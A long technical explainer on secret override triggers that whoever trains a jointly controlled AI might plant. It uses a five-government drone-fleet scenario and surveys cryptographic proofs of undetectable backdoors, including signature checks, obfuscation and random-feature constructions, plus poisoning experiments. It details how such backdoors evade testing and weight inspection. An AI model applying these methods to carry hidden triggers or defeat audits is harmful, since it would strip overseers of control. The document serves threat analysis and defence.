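# Hidden override triggers planted by whoever trains a multi-party-controlled AI

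## What a hidden override in a jointly controlled AI would be

A hidden override is a secret condition under which a jointly controlled AI acts on the orders of one party alone. The other parties believe that the AI refuses every consequential action until enough parties approve, but whoever trained it has built in an exception without telling them. The question for them is whether they can find such an exception, remove it, or at least satisfy themselves that there is none.

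Jointly controlled AI of this kind appears to exist only in proposals so far, some of them quite concrete. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, contains a draft treaty for a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Nine countries, including the United States, would found the project, and major decisions would need the agreement of at least two-thirds of the founders. A central aim is to prevent any single country from controlling the resulting AI.

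### Weights, training and triggers

The systems at issue are large neural networks. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine its output for a given input. Developers set these numbers through training rather than by hand. Training software runs the model on a vast number of examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Fine-tuning is further training, on a smaller scale, of a model that already works. Developers use it, for instance, to turn a general text predictor into a helpful assistant or to make the assistant refuse certain requests.

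In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on secret tampering with AI, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) contrast this with ordinary software. Programmers write software as explicit instructions, and a security tool can flag an instruction that someone has altered. A model instead learns its behaviour from patterns in its training data. Tampering with it leaves somewhat different weights rather than an altered line of code, and an outsider has no record of what the weights would otherwise have been.

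This leaves room for a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. A trigger may be a meaningless phrase, a topic, a date or some feature of the surroundings. Banerjee and Aarne also describe backdoors with several triggers, which stay dormant until all the conditions hold at once. In their fictional scenario, foreign intelligence officers can add a second condition because the developer's test environment would not contain it.

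How much an outsider can check depends on access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes on its way to an answer. This tells the auditor much less than reading source code would, because the auditor can see every number but still has to work out what the numbers do.

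### A lock around the model, or a rule inside it

There are two quite different ways to make an AI wait for a quorum, the minimum number of approvals.

One way to share control of an AI is to put a lock around the model. Cryptographers can split a key among *n* holders so that any *k* of them can reconstruct it, while a smaller group learns nothing useful. If the technology allows, Forethought's treaty would take this approach by having the project encrypt the model's weights and distribute the parts among the founding members, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Every founder's leadership would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. Half of those data centres would be in the United States, and the precautions are meant to protect against the United States trying to seize the whole project once AGI exists.

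A lock determines when the model runs, but not whom it obeys once it is running. Ordinarily, a computer can run a model only when it holds the weights in usable form. If six of the nine founders unlock the model for a legitimate purpose, whoever holds the machines may then be able to copy the weights, or keep the model running and give it other work.

The other way is to train the rule into the weights. The result is a quorum-trained AI, which has learned to refuse to act without enough approvals, much as a commercial chatbot has learned to refuse to help with bomb-making. A thief who copies the model, or a government that sends soldiers into the data centre, gets a model that still refuses. This is an advantage over the lock, so someone designing joint control might want the learned rule as well.

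With a lock, each party can send its own engineers to read the code, hold its own share of the key, and write its own version of the software if it doubts the supplier. But when the rule is learned, one party trains the model and gives the others a file of numbers. Everything the others believe about the rule then depends on the trainer's honesty and competence, so they have to trust a single party, which the arrangement was set up to avoid.

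Voting on the AI's rules does not prevent a hidden override. Under Forethought's treaty, the founders would decide by a two-thirds majority on the fundamentals of the document that describes how the AI should behave, but the project would contract out development to one or more companies, which would control the weights. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a study of how a few people might use AI to seize a state, makes a small recommendation that seems to reflect a similar worry. It recommends that autonomous weapons have a hard-coded remote off-switch that does not rely on a neural network having learned the right behavior.

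### Five parties, three approvals, one trainer

Suppose that five governments, A to E, jointly own a fleet of military drones and a single AI model that commands it. Government A trained the model. Each government runs a copy in its own data centre, and each copy directs a fifth of the fleet. The model must not take any consequential action unless at least three of the five governments approve. Ordinary software checks the digital signatures on the approvals and gives the model a list of who has signed. The model does everything else, including judging whether an action such as moving forty drones to a border counts as consequential.

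Write *n(x)* for the number of valid approvals that accompany a request *x* for consequential action. If A is honest, it delivers a model that follows this rule:

act on *x* if and only if *n(x)* ≥ 3.

If A is dishonest, it delivers a model with one more clause:

act on *x* if and only if *n(x)* ≥ 3, or *x* contains the trigger.

The two models differ only on requests that contain the trigger and lack a quorum. Everywhere else their behaviour is the same.

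Suppose the other four governments test the model they have received. Five parties can approve or withhold approval in 32 combinations, of which 16 reach a quorum and 16 fall short. The testers try every combination with 10,000 different requests, which makes 320,000 tests. Unless one of those requests contains the trigger, a model with a hidden override and one without it produce identical results, acting in half the tests and refusing in the other half. The testers learn that A's model follows the quorum rule, but almost nothing about whether the rule has an exception.

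Trying more requests would be unlikely to reveal a well-made trigger. If the trigger were a random string of ten letters and digits, there would be 62¹⁰, or about 8.4 × 10¹⁷, possibilities. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 26,600 years. Blind guessing is the crudest kind of search, and a badly made trigger might also respond to near misses, so the arithmetic shows only that ordinary acceptance testing is the wrong way to look for a trigger.

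Learned rules are rarely perfect, which also helps a dishonest trainer. If a model with no hidden override breaks the quorum rule once in 100,000 requests, a tester who catches one unauthorised action may not be able to tell from the action alone whether it was a planted exception or an ordinary fault.

### Why not just retrain the model?

Why would Government A plant a secret trigger when it knows how to train the model and could wait for a crisis, fine-tune the quorum rule out of its own copy, and use that copy?

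A hidden override is perhaps worth the effort only when something prevents the party training the AI from simply replacing it with another model. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note by Tom Davidson, makes this point about AI companies. If a company does not reliably stop people from replacing a deployed model, the easiest path to a secretly loyal AI is probably to substitute one that somebody has openly trained or instructed to be loyal. Davidson suspects that leading companies are in this position now.

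In the five-party case, the governments could probably detect a retrained copy by comparing fingerprints, which are short codes computed from the weights that change if the weights change. The comparison would not detect an override that A planted before anyone took the first fingerprint, since the override is part of the model that all five agreed to use.

Retraining its own copy would give A control of only a fifth of the fleet. The override is also present in the copies that B, C, D and E run, and it works on any of them that A can get the trigger to. It takes effect immediately, whereas retraining takes time and computing power at a moment when the partners are likely to be watching.

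A hidden override also gives A deniability. A model that openly takes orders from A is evidence of what A did. With a hidden override, the model might follow the quorum rule for three years and then break it one afternoon. A would have nothing to deny until then, and could plausibly blame a malfunction afterward.

### Where the override sits among secret loyalties

The hidden override belongs to a wider family of threats, called secret loyalties, that researchers have recently begun to study. Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without operators, auditors or users being aware of it. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises their account, in which these loyalties vary in how broadly they activate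 and how broadly they act. Activation ranges from a loyalty that appears only in response to a trigger the attacker has defined to one where the model continually assesses its situation for itself. Action ranges from a single act fixed in advance to whatever the model judges would serve the principal.

| | What sets it off | Who chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| Simple backdoor | A fixed trigger | The attacker, at training time |
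| Hidden override | A fixed trigger | The principal, at the moment of use |
| Password-triggered loyalty | A fixed trigger | The model |
| Always-on loyalty | The model's reading of its situation | The model |

The override is at the narrow end of the first axis but fits the second less well. If the trigger releases a specific strike on a specific target, the override is an ordinary backdoor. If the trigger makes the AI follow any order from A, the AI could take a wide range of actions, but it does not judge what would benefit A, because A gives the orders.

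The closest match in the literature is a password that removes a model's safety restrictions, so that it obeys whatever instructions follow. Forethought's note on data poisoning describes this as one of three attacks. Davidson considers it a lot less worrying than a password-triggered or always-on loyalty, though perhaps much harder to defend against. For the five governments, it would not be less worrying. In Davidson's scenario, the attacker must still use the unrestricted model to corrupt later models before seizing anything. The governments' model already commands drones, so the attack is complete once the password removes the quorum rule. Davidson's point about the difficulty of defence may well still apply.

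A narrow override might be harder to catch than a broad loyalty, for several reasons given in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, an essay on what detection methods should look for. A broadly loyal model has to represent who its principal is and what that principal wants. It also has to weigh opportunities against the risk of discovery, potentially on every input, and this deliberation may leave traces even when the model decides to do nothing. Training a model to do all this probably takes a lot of data, whereas a simple backdoor takes very little. The essay cites work by Souly and colleagues in which 250 malicious documents were enough for models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. An exception to a thoroughly trained refusal might need more than that, but the trainer, unlike an outside attacker, does not have to sneak its examples into the training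 data.

The same essay points out that a secret loyalty has few plausible principals, so defenders can list them and test for each one. With five governments, the list is very short. But knowing that A is the likely principal does not tell B what A's trigger is, and the essay concedes that defenders are in a weaker position when a password is involved.

### One decisive act, or a long campaign

Davidson and colleagues are mostly worried about the broad kind, a secret loyalty, by which they mean a system that reliably and flexibly works for its true controllers. They mention in a note that it may well be possible to insert "trojans", which control a model's behaviour on a few rare inputs, but they don't pursue these further. Their focus makes sense given their scenario, in which a chief executive has the company's AI systems make the next generation secretly loyal, that generation does the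 same to its successor, and eventually loyal systems end up in the army and carry out a coup. Such a loyalty cannot consist of a few fixed responses, because it has to survive several rounds of redesign, pass the military's tests and then act in circumstances nobody could have listed years earlier.

The five-party trainer needs much less because the AI already has the drones. Davidson and colleagues observe that reviewing a model's logs after the fact helps significantly only if the attacker needs many bad responses, and that for AI in military use, a single one might be enough for catastrophe. In their historical cases, sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, so a small force can be enough if it acts at the right moment and nobody else intervenes.

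However, the first use of an override alerts the other four governments, who can then shut down their copies or use a kill switch. A narrow override is therefore enough when its first use removes their ability to respond, or does something irreversible that A wanted done. It would work poorly for ruling over alert and hostile partners for years. For that, A would want the flexible loyalty that Davidson and colleagues describe, which is harder to plant.

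### Who would plant one, and why

Davidson and colleagues think the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI project, mainly because of the opportunities an executive would have. Other possibilities are government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries. Executives already have wide authority over their companies. Once AI systems do most AI development, an executive could have them do the tampering too, and few human colleagues would be in a position to notice. Outside auditors may have weaker AI tools than the company, or too little access to the model's internals and training data. In April 2025 they judged that building a flexible loyalty into a prominent model without being noticed would still be very difficult, but they expected advances in AI to change that.

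*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a later essay on the same threat, gives a similar list. Its main suspects are company leaders and states. Company leaders can get around security and monitoring, and their jobs will be among the last to be automated. The author expects several states to have covert insiders at the leading companies by the time AI research is automated.

Both accounts complicate the five-party example, because the party responsible for the training may not be the one who controls it in practice. If Government A hired a company to do the work, the override could serve an executive there, or a foreign intelligence service with someone on the company's staff. A's assurance to its partners, even if sincere, would then give them little reason to believe that the AI had no override.

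A trainer could plant an override as insurance, without plotting a coup from the start, and sincerely hope never to use it. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible cases begin with someone who wants a moderate amount of power, or who believes that holding back would lead to disaster. A's defence ministry, for example, might reason that three of the five partners could be unreachable or deadlocked during a missile attack, so it would be prudent to have a private way past the quorum.

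Davidson and colleagues also propose something very close to a quorum rule. They argue that no single person should be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup, and they suggest two ways to prevent this. Orders could pass down the existing chain of command, with junior officers each in charge of a small group of autonomous weapons. Alternatively, large groups of weapons could act together, but only after several people approve their orders, with more approvals for larger changes of objective and perhaps a court that can veto unlawful orders.

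The paper lists the approval requirement as a remedy for a flawed command structure, meaning AI that openly answers to one leader. Against secret loyalties it recommends other measures, chiefly buying military AI from several independent projects so that no one supplier could succeed by treachery alone. That division seems right, because an approval requirement constrains only people who give orders through the proper channel, and a hidden override bypasses that channel.

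### The nearest experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained a model to require approvals from several named parties, added a secret override for one of them, and tested whether auditors could find or remove it.

The closest work is *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026). Lamerton and Roger built model organisms, which are models given a deliberate flaw so that others can test detection methods on them. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, a family of openly available chat models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. Under narrow conditions, the models encourage users to take extreme harmful actions that favour a particular politician. Otherwise, they behave as standard helpful assistants.

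Much of this matches the five-party case: a named principal, narrow activation, and unremarkable behaviour otherwise. But Lamerton and Roger's models talk to users, and there is no approval rule for the trigger to overcome. In a quorum-trained AI, the exception would have to coexist with a refusal that the trainer had reinforced across thousands of cases and that the other parties had tested hard. That conflict might make the exception easier to detect, because the same weights would contain two opposed dispositions, or it might equally make the exception harder to notice, because so much of the model's visible behaviour would follow the rule.

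## Proofs that a planted trigger can be impossible to find

Testing can show that a hidden override is rare among ordinary requests, but it can't show that there is none. Suppose the override fires on a share *p* of the requests in a large pool, and testers draw *n* of them at random. The chance that none of the *n* requests triggers it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small and falls to 5% when *pn* reaches about 3. If *n* tests don't trigger the override, the testers can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*n*.

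The four governments' 320,000 tests support a weaker bound than 320,000 different unapproved requests would. Half of the tests included a quorum, so an override would have made no difference, and the rest repeated the same 10,000 requests with different sets of approvals. If the trigger is something in the request itself, only 10,000 cases have been tested, and the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. Within that bound, a model that received a thousand unapproved requests a day could still act on one every three or four days.

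The bound also holds only for the pool the testers drew from, and A has no reason to pick a trigger that turns up there. If the trigger is a secret string of 128 random bits, a trillion random guesses would have about a 3 in 10²⁷ chance of hitting it. The testers' bound on *p* would be correct, since ordinary requests almost never contain the trigger, but it would be nearly useless to them because A can send the trigger whenever it likes.

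Auditors can do better than guess by choosing each test based on earlier results and, with white-box access, by studying the weights. But cryptographers have proved that for some models no practical search would find the trigger, provided that certain well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. The five governments need to know whether their model is similar to any of these.

### What "undetectable" means

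In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) formally define an undetectable backdoor. In their definition, an honest trainer runs a declared procedure, Train, while a dishonest trainer runs Backdoor, which produces a model and a secret key for activating the backdoor. Both procedures involve random choices, so each could produce many different models. An auditor receives one model and has to judge which procedure produced it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient auditor can do noticeably better than guessing.

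In symbols, let *h* be a model from Train and *h̃* a model from Backdoor. Let Test be any algorithm that examines a model and outputs 1 if it raises an alarm. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient Test,

|Pr[Test(*h*) = 1] − Pr[Test(*h̃*) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ).

Here λ is the security parameter, roughly the length of the secret key. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of λ. negl(λ) is a quantity that, as λ grows, eventually becomes smaller than 1/λ, 1/λ², and so on for every fixed power of λ. In practice, an efficient test that catches a tenth of the backdoored models must also flag about a tenth of the honest ones.

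The definition has a black-box and a white-box version, which differ in the access Test has. In the white-box version, Goldwasser and colleagues also give Test the training data.

The definition compares a backdoored model with the output of one particular honest procedure, so a proof may no longer apply if the auditors can insist on a different procedure. The definition also concerns whether a backdoor is present, not whether anyone can find the trigger. An auditor might see that a model contains a secret check but be unable to work out what satisfies it. Knowing that a backdoor is present would mostly be enough for the other four governments, because they could refuse the model.

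### Signatures as triggers

The black-box result of Goldwasser and colleagues relies on digital signatures. A signature scheme gives its owner a secret key and a matching public key. The owner signs a message with the secret key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key.

The dishonest trainer builds the public key and the checking procedure into the model, alongside the original network. The new model treats part of each input as a possible signature σ on the rest of the input, which consists of some content *w* and a bit *y* that encodes the answer the trainer wants:

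- *h̃*(*w*, *y*, σ) = the answer encoded by *y*, if σ is a valid signature on (*w*, *y*);
- *h̃*(*w*, *y*, σ) = *h*(*w*, *y*, σ), otherwise.

In the case of the five governments, A wants the answer "act". The two models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so an auditor who found such an input would have forged a signature. The construction works for every training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. This is among the weakest assumptions cryptographers make.

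The trigger stays hidden even from an auditor who has the weights. The network contains the public key, which is enough to recognise a signature but not to produce one, so no efficient procedure can find an input on which the two models disagree. Seeing an old trigger doesn't help either, because each signature covers only one message. If B intercepted A's override for one order, B couldn't use it to issue a different order. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

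They also prove that a trainer can rebuild any network so that further training by gradient descent, the usual method, leaves every weight unchanged. The rebuilt network has one extra layer and is larger by at most a constant factor. A partner could not remove the backdoor from such a network by fine-tuning it, but would presumably notice that fine-tuning had no effect.

The weakness is that Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide the check from someone who reads the weights, and Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, describe it as easy to discover by inspection. A's partners can therefore look for the check if they get the weights, but if A offers them only an interface, the theorem means that their tests can't rule out an override.

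### Hiding the backdoor in the random numbers

To defeat an auditor who reads every weight, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to a much simpler kind of model, based on random Fourier features. The trainer draws a large number of random vectors *g*₁, …, *g*ₘ and random offsets *b*₁, …, *b*ₘ, and never changes them. Training adjusts only the weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₘ in the sum

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ)) ),

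where ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ is the inner product of the two vectors, and the sign of the sum is the model's yes-or-no answer.

An honest trainer draws the vectors *g*ᵢ from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. A dishonest trainer draws them from a distribution that looks the same in almost every direction, but along one secret direction the vectors fall into thin, evenly spaced bands. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes" because of the bands. Adding the secret key to an input changes every ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ by very nearly a whole number plus one half. Shifting a cosine by half a cycle reverses its sign, so every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer.

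To detect the backdoor, an auditor would have to tell banded vectors from ordinary Gaussian ones without knowing the direction, which is a version of a problem called continuous learning with errors. An efficient solution would also solve problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers and have based a new generation of encryption on them. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. This construction relies on the difficulty of detecting a slight excess of variance along a secret direction, a problem known as sparse PCA. Its guarantee is somewhat weaker, as Eggen and colleagues note, because an auditor's advantage shrinks towards zero without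 becoming negligible in the sense defined above.

The trainer, A, tampers only with the random numbers and does everything else honestly. It could therefore prove to its partners that it had run the agreed program on the agreed data, and the backdoor would still be there. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the auditor could supply the random numbers, or that several servers could generate them jointly. Joint generation would suit five governments that don't trust one another.

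This backdoor has two drawbacks for the trainer. Its key is the same for every input, so anyone who obtains an input both with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other and use the key themselves. More seriously, an outsider who doesn't have the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work at least as well as the trainer's. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report this second drawback in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* and credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation. A model like this would be a poor choice for joint control even if A were honest, since any of the five governments, or a hacker, could probably get past the quorum rule.

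In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) tested the construction with ordinary scientific software. With inputs of 64 numbers and 1,200 random features, the real key changed 87% of the model's answers, while a random key changed 49%, which is what chance would give. A better choice of one parameter raised the real key's rate to over 99%. Six standard statistical checks showed no significant difference between backdoored and clean models.

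The failure of those six checks is weak evidence, though, because they also found no difference between two clean models that the team had generated separately. By the paper's own reasoning, checks with enough statistical power would have found one. Collins and colleagues also caution that the hardness results apply as the dimensions grow, so they don't show that dimensions this small offer any cryptographic protection. They add that the definition leaves out a risk from input logs, where repeated use of the same key could leave a visible pattern even though the model itself looks clean.

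### What obfuscation adds

Program obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves exactly as before but nobody can make sense of the code, which makes it an obvious way to hide a signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues considered it but thought that the best available guarantee, indistinguishability obfuscation, was too weak to give white-box undetectability in any simple way. Under that guarantee, if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. A backdoored program and a clean one give different outputs on some inputs, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to them.

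In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues got around this partly by assuming that an honest trainer also obfuscates the model. The honest trainer trains a network in any way, converts it into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit, and converts the result back into a network. The dishonest trainer does the same but adds a backdoor just before obfuscating.

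The backdoor uses a pseudorandom generator *G*, a function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. The trainer picks a secret seed *s* of λ bits and stores the 2λ-bit string *G*(*s*) in the circuit. The backdoor opens when a certain part of the input, *u*, satisfies *G*(*u*) = *G*(*s*). The argument that nobody can detect the backdoor goes roughly as follows.

1. Imagine that the circuit contained a truly random string *r* of 2λ bits in place of *G*(*s*). There are 2^(2λ) such strings, and *G* can produce at most 2^λ of them. The chance that any input at all would open the backdoor is therefore at most 2^(−λ), which is about 3 in 10³⁹ when λ is 128.
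2. So the circuit containing *r* almost certainly behaves like the honest circuit on every input. Once the trainer has made the two circuits the same size, the obfuscation guarantee applies, and no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.
3. No efficient test can tell *G*(*s*) from *r*, because that is what it means for *G* to be secure. It follows that no efficient test can tell the backdoored circuit from the honest one.

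Kalavasis and colleagues also include a signature check, so that someone who sees one trigger can't make others.

Kalavasis and colleagues extend their method to language models by putting two complete models inside the one that the trainer delivers. An honest model handles ordinary prompts, and a malicious one takes over when the prompt contains the secret. For the quorum rule, the malicious model would obey A. The trainer can hide the secret in an image or a financial record by making tiny changes to the numbers, but text has no insignificant digits to change. The paper therefore assumes that the trainer has a steganographic function, which hides a string of bits in a prompt without changing its apparent meaning and can recover the bits afterwards. Kalavasis and colleagues don't build such a function, and offer only a toy illustration in which deliberate typing errors stand for ones and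 correct spellings for zeros. They also leave out the signature check, because it is unclear how to divide a text into a message and a signature. Without that check, somebody who learned the secret from one triggered prompt could presumably use it in others.

This is the most general white-box theorem of the group, but it relies heavily on the assumption that honest trainers obfuscate. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the honest models are contrived, since they too must contain obfuscated circuits, and that the method is far too inefficient to use. Kalavasis and colleagues themselves call their constructions purely theoretical. They suggest that a company might obfuscate a model to protect its intellectual property and any private information in its training data. A could make a similar argument about military secrets. But its partners would be foolish to accept an obfuscated model on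 those grounds, because the theorem shows that inspecting one could never reassure them.

### Triggers that nobody can elicit from a transformer

Draguns and colleagues (2024) worked directly on transformers, the architecture behind almost all large language models. As Eggen and colleagues summarise it, the paper claims that no adversary with realistic computing power can elicit the backdoored behaviour, even with full access to the weights. To achieve this, Draguns and colleagues put cryptographic functions into the weights using compiled modules, which are small programs translated into weights instead of letting training find them.

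If the claim is right, the construction would defeat trigger inversion, the reconstruction of an unknown trigger from the weights, which is one of the most natural methods for B to try. It would also defeat red-teaming, in which people or other AI systems try to provoke bad behaviour, however long they kept trying. But Eggen and colleagues say the construction is not fully undetectable to an auditor who can read the weights, so B might be able to tell that the model contains something odd without being able to trigger it.

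This could put B in a difficult political position, because B would have a suspicious block of weights but couldn't show that it does anything, and A could insist that it was harmless. B can protect itself without winning that argument if the partners have agreed beforehand that an unexplained component is enough reason to reject a model.

### Attempts to reach ordinary networks

Three constructions from 2026 try to bring white-box undetectability closer to the networks that people actually use.

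Bogdanov and colleagues prove that backdoors in deep networks with any number of layers can be undetectable even to an auditor with unlimited computing power. When the first layer compresses *n* input numbers into *m*, the distributions of honest and backdoored models differ by at most about √(*m*/*n*), leaving aside logarithmic factors. If *m* is a hundredth of *n*, such an auditor would do only about ten percentage points better than chance. But the proof requires a first layer of random numbers that training never alters, and large language models ordinarily learn theirs. It also requires that the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.

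This backdoor also gives the trainer less than an override. It provides a secret vector *z* such that, for any input *x*, *x* and *x* + *z* produce almost the same output. In principle, A could take a request that has three approvals, add *z*, and get the same decision. That would be an override only if *x* + *z* were a usable request with fewer than three approvals, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

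Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, take image classifiers that someone else has trained, add a faint signal along a secret direction in the last few layers, and cover it with random noise. Assuming sparse PCA is hard, they prove that no efficient test can tell the result from a clean classifier with the same noise added. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.5 to 8 percentage points.

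Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training doesn't produce a classifier with noise added to its weights. Choudhary and colleagues reply that the noisy classifier gives the same answers as the original and has no planted trigger, so any detector that flags it is raising a false alarm. This seems right for a public repository that screens thousands of models and can't reject all the unusual ones. It is much less persuasive for five governments considering a single model, because they can tolerate a false alarm and could ask A why it added noise to the weights.

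Eggen and colleagues avoid the noise by using a direction the network has already learned. A network that can tell cats from dogs must contain some internal direction that separates the two. They strengthen such a direction, then compute a small change to the image that pushes the network along it. They conjecture that an auditor without a clean copy of the model for comparison can't detect the tampering, but they don't prove this. The idea may matter more for quorum-trained AI than the experiments do, because a model that acts on approved requests and refuses the rest must also separate the two internally. A trainer might be able to exploit that separation without adding anything foreign to the model. Nobody appears to have tried this with a language model.

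### Which of these proofs apply to the five governments' model

The AI in the five-party example would most likely be a large language model or a similar model, trained by gradient descent and then fine-tuned to follow the quorum rule.

| Result | Models it covers | What the auditor can examine | Ordinary large language model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any | Inputs and outputs | Yes, with a signature check added |
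| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer with random weights | Everything | No |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any that honest trainers would obfuscate | Everything | Only if obfuscated, and given a way to hide codes in text |
| Draguns and colleagues | Transformers with compiled modules | Everything, but the claim is only that nobody can elicit the trigger | Only with the modules added |
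| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Everything | No |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Image classifiers with added noise | Everything | No |
| Eggen and colleagues | Image classifiers | Everything, but this is a conjecture | No |

Partners who can only query the model cannot establish that it has no override, however many queries they make, because the signature theorem applies to whatever model A has trained. For partners who hold the weights, none of these theorems shows that an override in an ordinarily trained language model would be undetectable, but that isn't evidence that they would find one. A could fine-tune the model to respond to a random password, and no proof shows whether an auditor would find such a backdoor. Experiments are needed to measure how well practical scanners detect backdoors of that kind.

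A would probably have to build the stronger protections by hand. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a trainer can't install a cryptographically protected trigger just by labelling training examples, so A would need another way to write the check into the weights. Checking a signature takes exact arithmetic in which a single wrong bit changes the result. Bogdanov and colleagues observe that such operations are hard to express in the kind of network that can learn from noisy data. A block of weights that performed them would probably look quite different from the weights around it to someone who looked in the right place.

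That is less comforting because the model may have hundreds of billions of weights, and there doesn't seem to be a published test of whether auditors could find a signature check in a model that large if its builder had tried to disguise it. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that certain lattice-based signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep. They suggest that these would look more like the product of ordinary training, though they couldn't prove it.

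A might also have an innocent explanation for a hidden trigger. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that their hidden vector could serve as proof of who trained the model, so a trainer caught with one could call it a mark of ownership. The five governments could make such excuses less plausible by keeping cryptography out of the model. In the example, ordinary software already verifies the approvals, so the model has no legitimate reason to contain a signature check. If the designers had asked the model to verify the approvals itself, it would need five public keys, and adding a sixth could be enough to create an override.

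The partners could also limit what reaches the model. All the cryptographic triggers need room in the input, typically a hundred bits or more. If the software accepted only requests in a strict format with, say, 2³⁰ possible messages, the partners could try every one of them. That would take about a billion tests for each set of approvals, or 18 minutes at a million tests per second. The guarantee would then cover every request the model could receive, provided that it handled each one separately and always in the same way. But a model that commands drones presumably also needs maps, intelligence reports and camera footage, and a single photograph has room for thousands of bits.

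## Proofs that limit the planter, or remove a trigger without finding it

The simplest way for A to plant an override is poisoning, which means adding chosen examples to the training data. A would include requests that contain the trigger, labelled "act", and similar requests without it, labelled "refuse", so that the model learns to act on such requests only when they contain the trigger. Kaneko proves that A can't plant a cryptographic trigger by poisoning alone, and the proof also shows how B might reconstruct the triggers that A can plant.

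### Planting by example is a kind of learning

Let *V*(*x*) be 1 if request *x* is a trigger and 0 otherwise. In Kaneko's definition of poisoning, the trainer draws *m* requests from some distribution, labels each one with *V*, and runs a procedure, Train, on the labelled sample *S*. The trainer may choose a distribution with many triggers, but information about *V* can reach the model only through the labels, so the architecture, the starting weights and the random choices in training must be independent of *V*. Planting succeeds if the finished model misses at most a share ε₁ of new triggers and fires on at most a share ε₀ of other requests.

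Now suppose that B has a labelled sample of the same size from the same distribution. B runs Train on it and checks whether the resulting model fires on a new request *x*:

*h*(*x*) = 1 if Train(*S*) fires on *x*, and 0 otherwise.

This *h* is a classifier for triggers. It misclassifies at most a fraction max(ε₁, ε₀) of all requests, since those are the error rates of a successful planting. So a procedure that installs a trigger condition through labels is also a learner for that condition, and B can use it as well as A can. The argument assumes that B knows the whole procedure except *V*.

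If *V* is easy to learn, B can therefore reconstruct it with no more labelled examples than A used. If *V* is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, A can't plant it through labels. For example, suppose A wants the model to obey any order that carries a correct authentication code, which only someone with A's key can compute for that order. Cryptographers design these codes so that nobody without the key can tell correct codes from false ones, however many labelled examples they have seen. A could train the model on 100,000 orders with correct codes and 100,000 with false ones, and the model might memorise them all, but it couldn't tell whether the code on a new order was correct.

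Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of sixteen whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The attacker fine-tuned a model to answer triggers with a fixed hostile phrase. The defender fine-tuned the same base model on the same number of labelled examples to say whether a list was a trigger. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied the sixteen numbers by sixteen secret weights, added the products, and called the list a trigger if the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. Guessing would give 50% accuracy under either rule. The table shows each side's accuracy on new lists after training on 10,000 triggers.

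| Model | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

The attacker's models scored 82% to 87% on their own training examples under the hard rule, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule. Sixteen numbers are too few to make the rule cryptographically secure, and a clever mathematician might crack it. But gradient descent, which a poisoning attacker has to rely on, fails to learn it.

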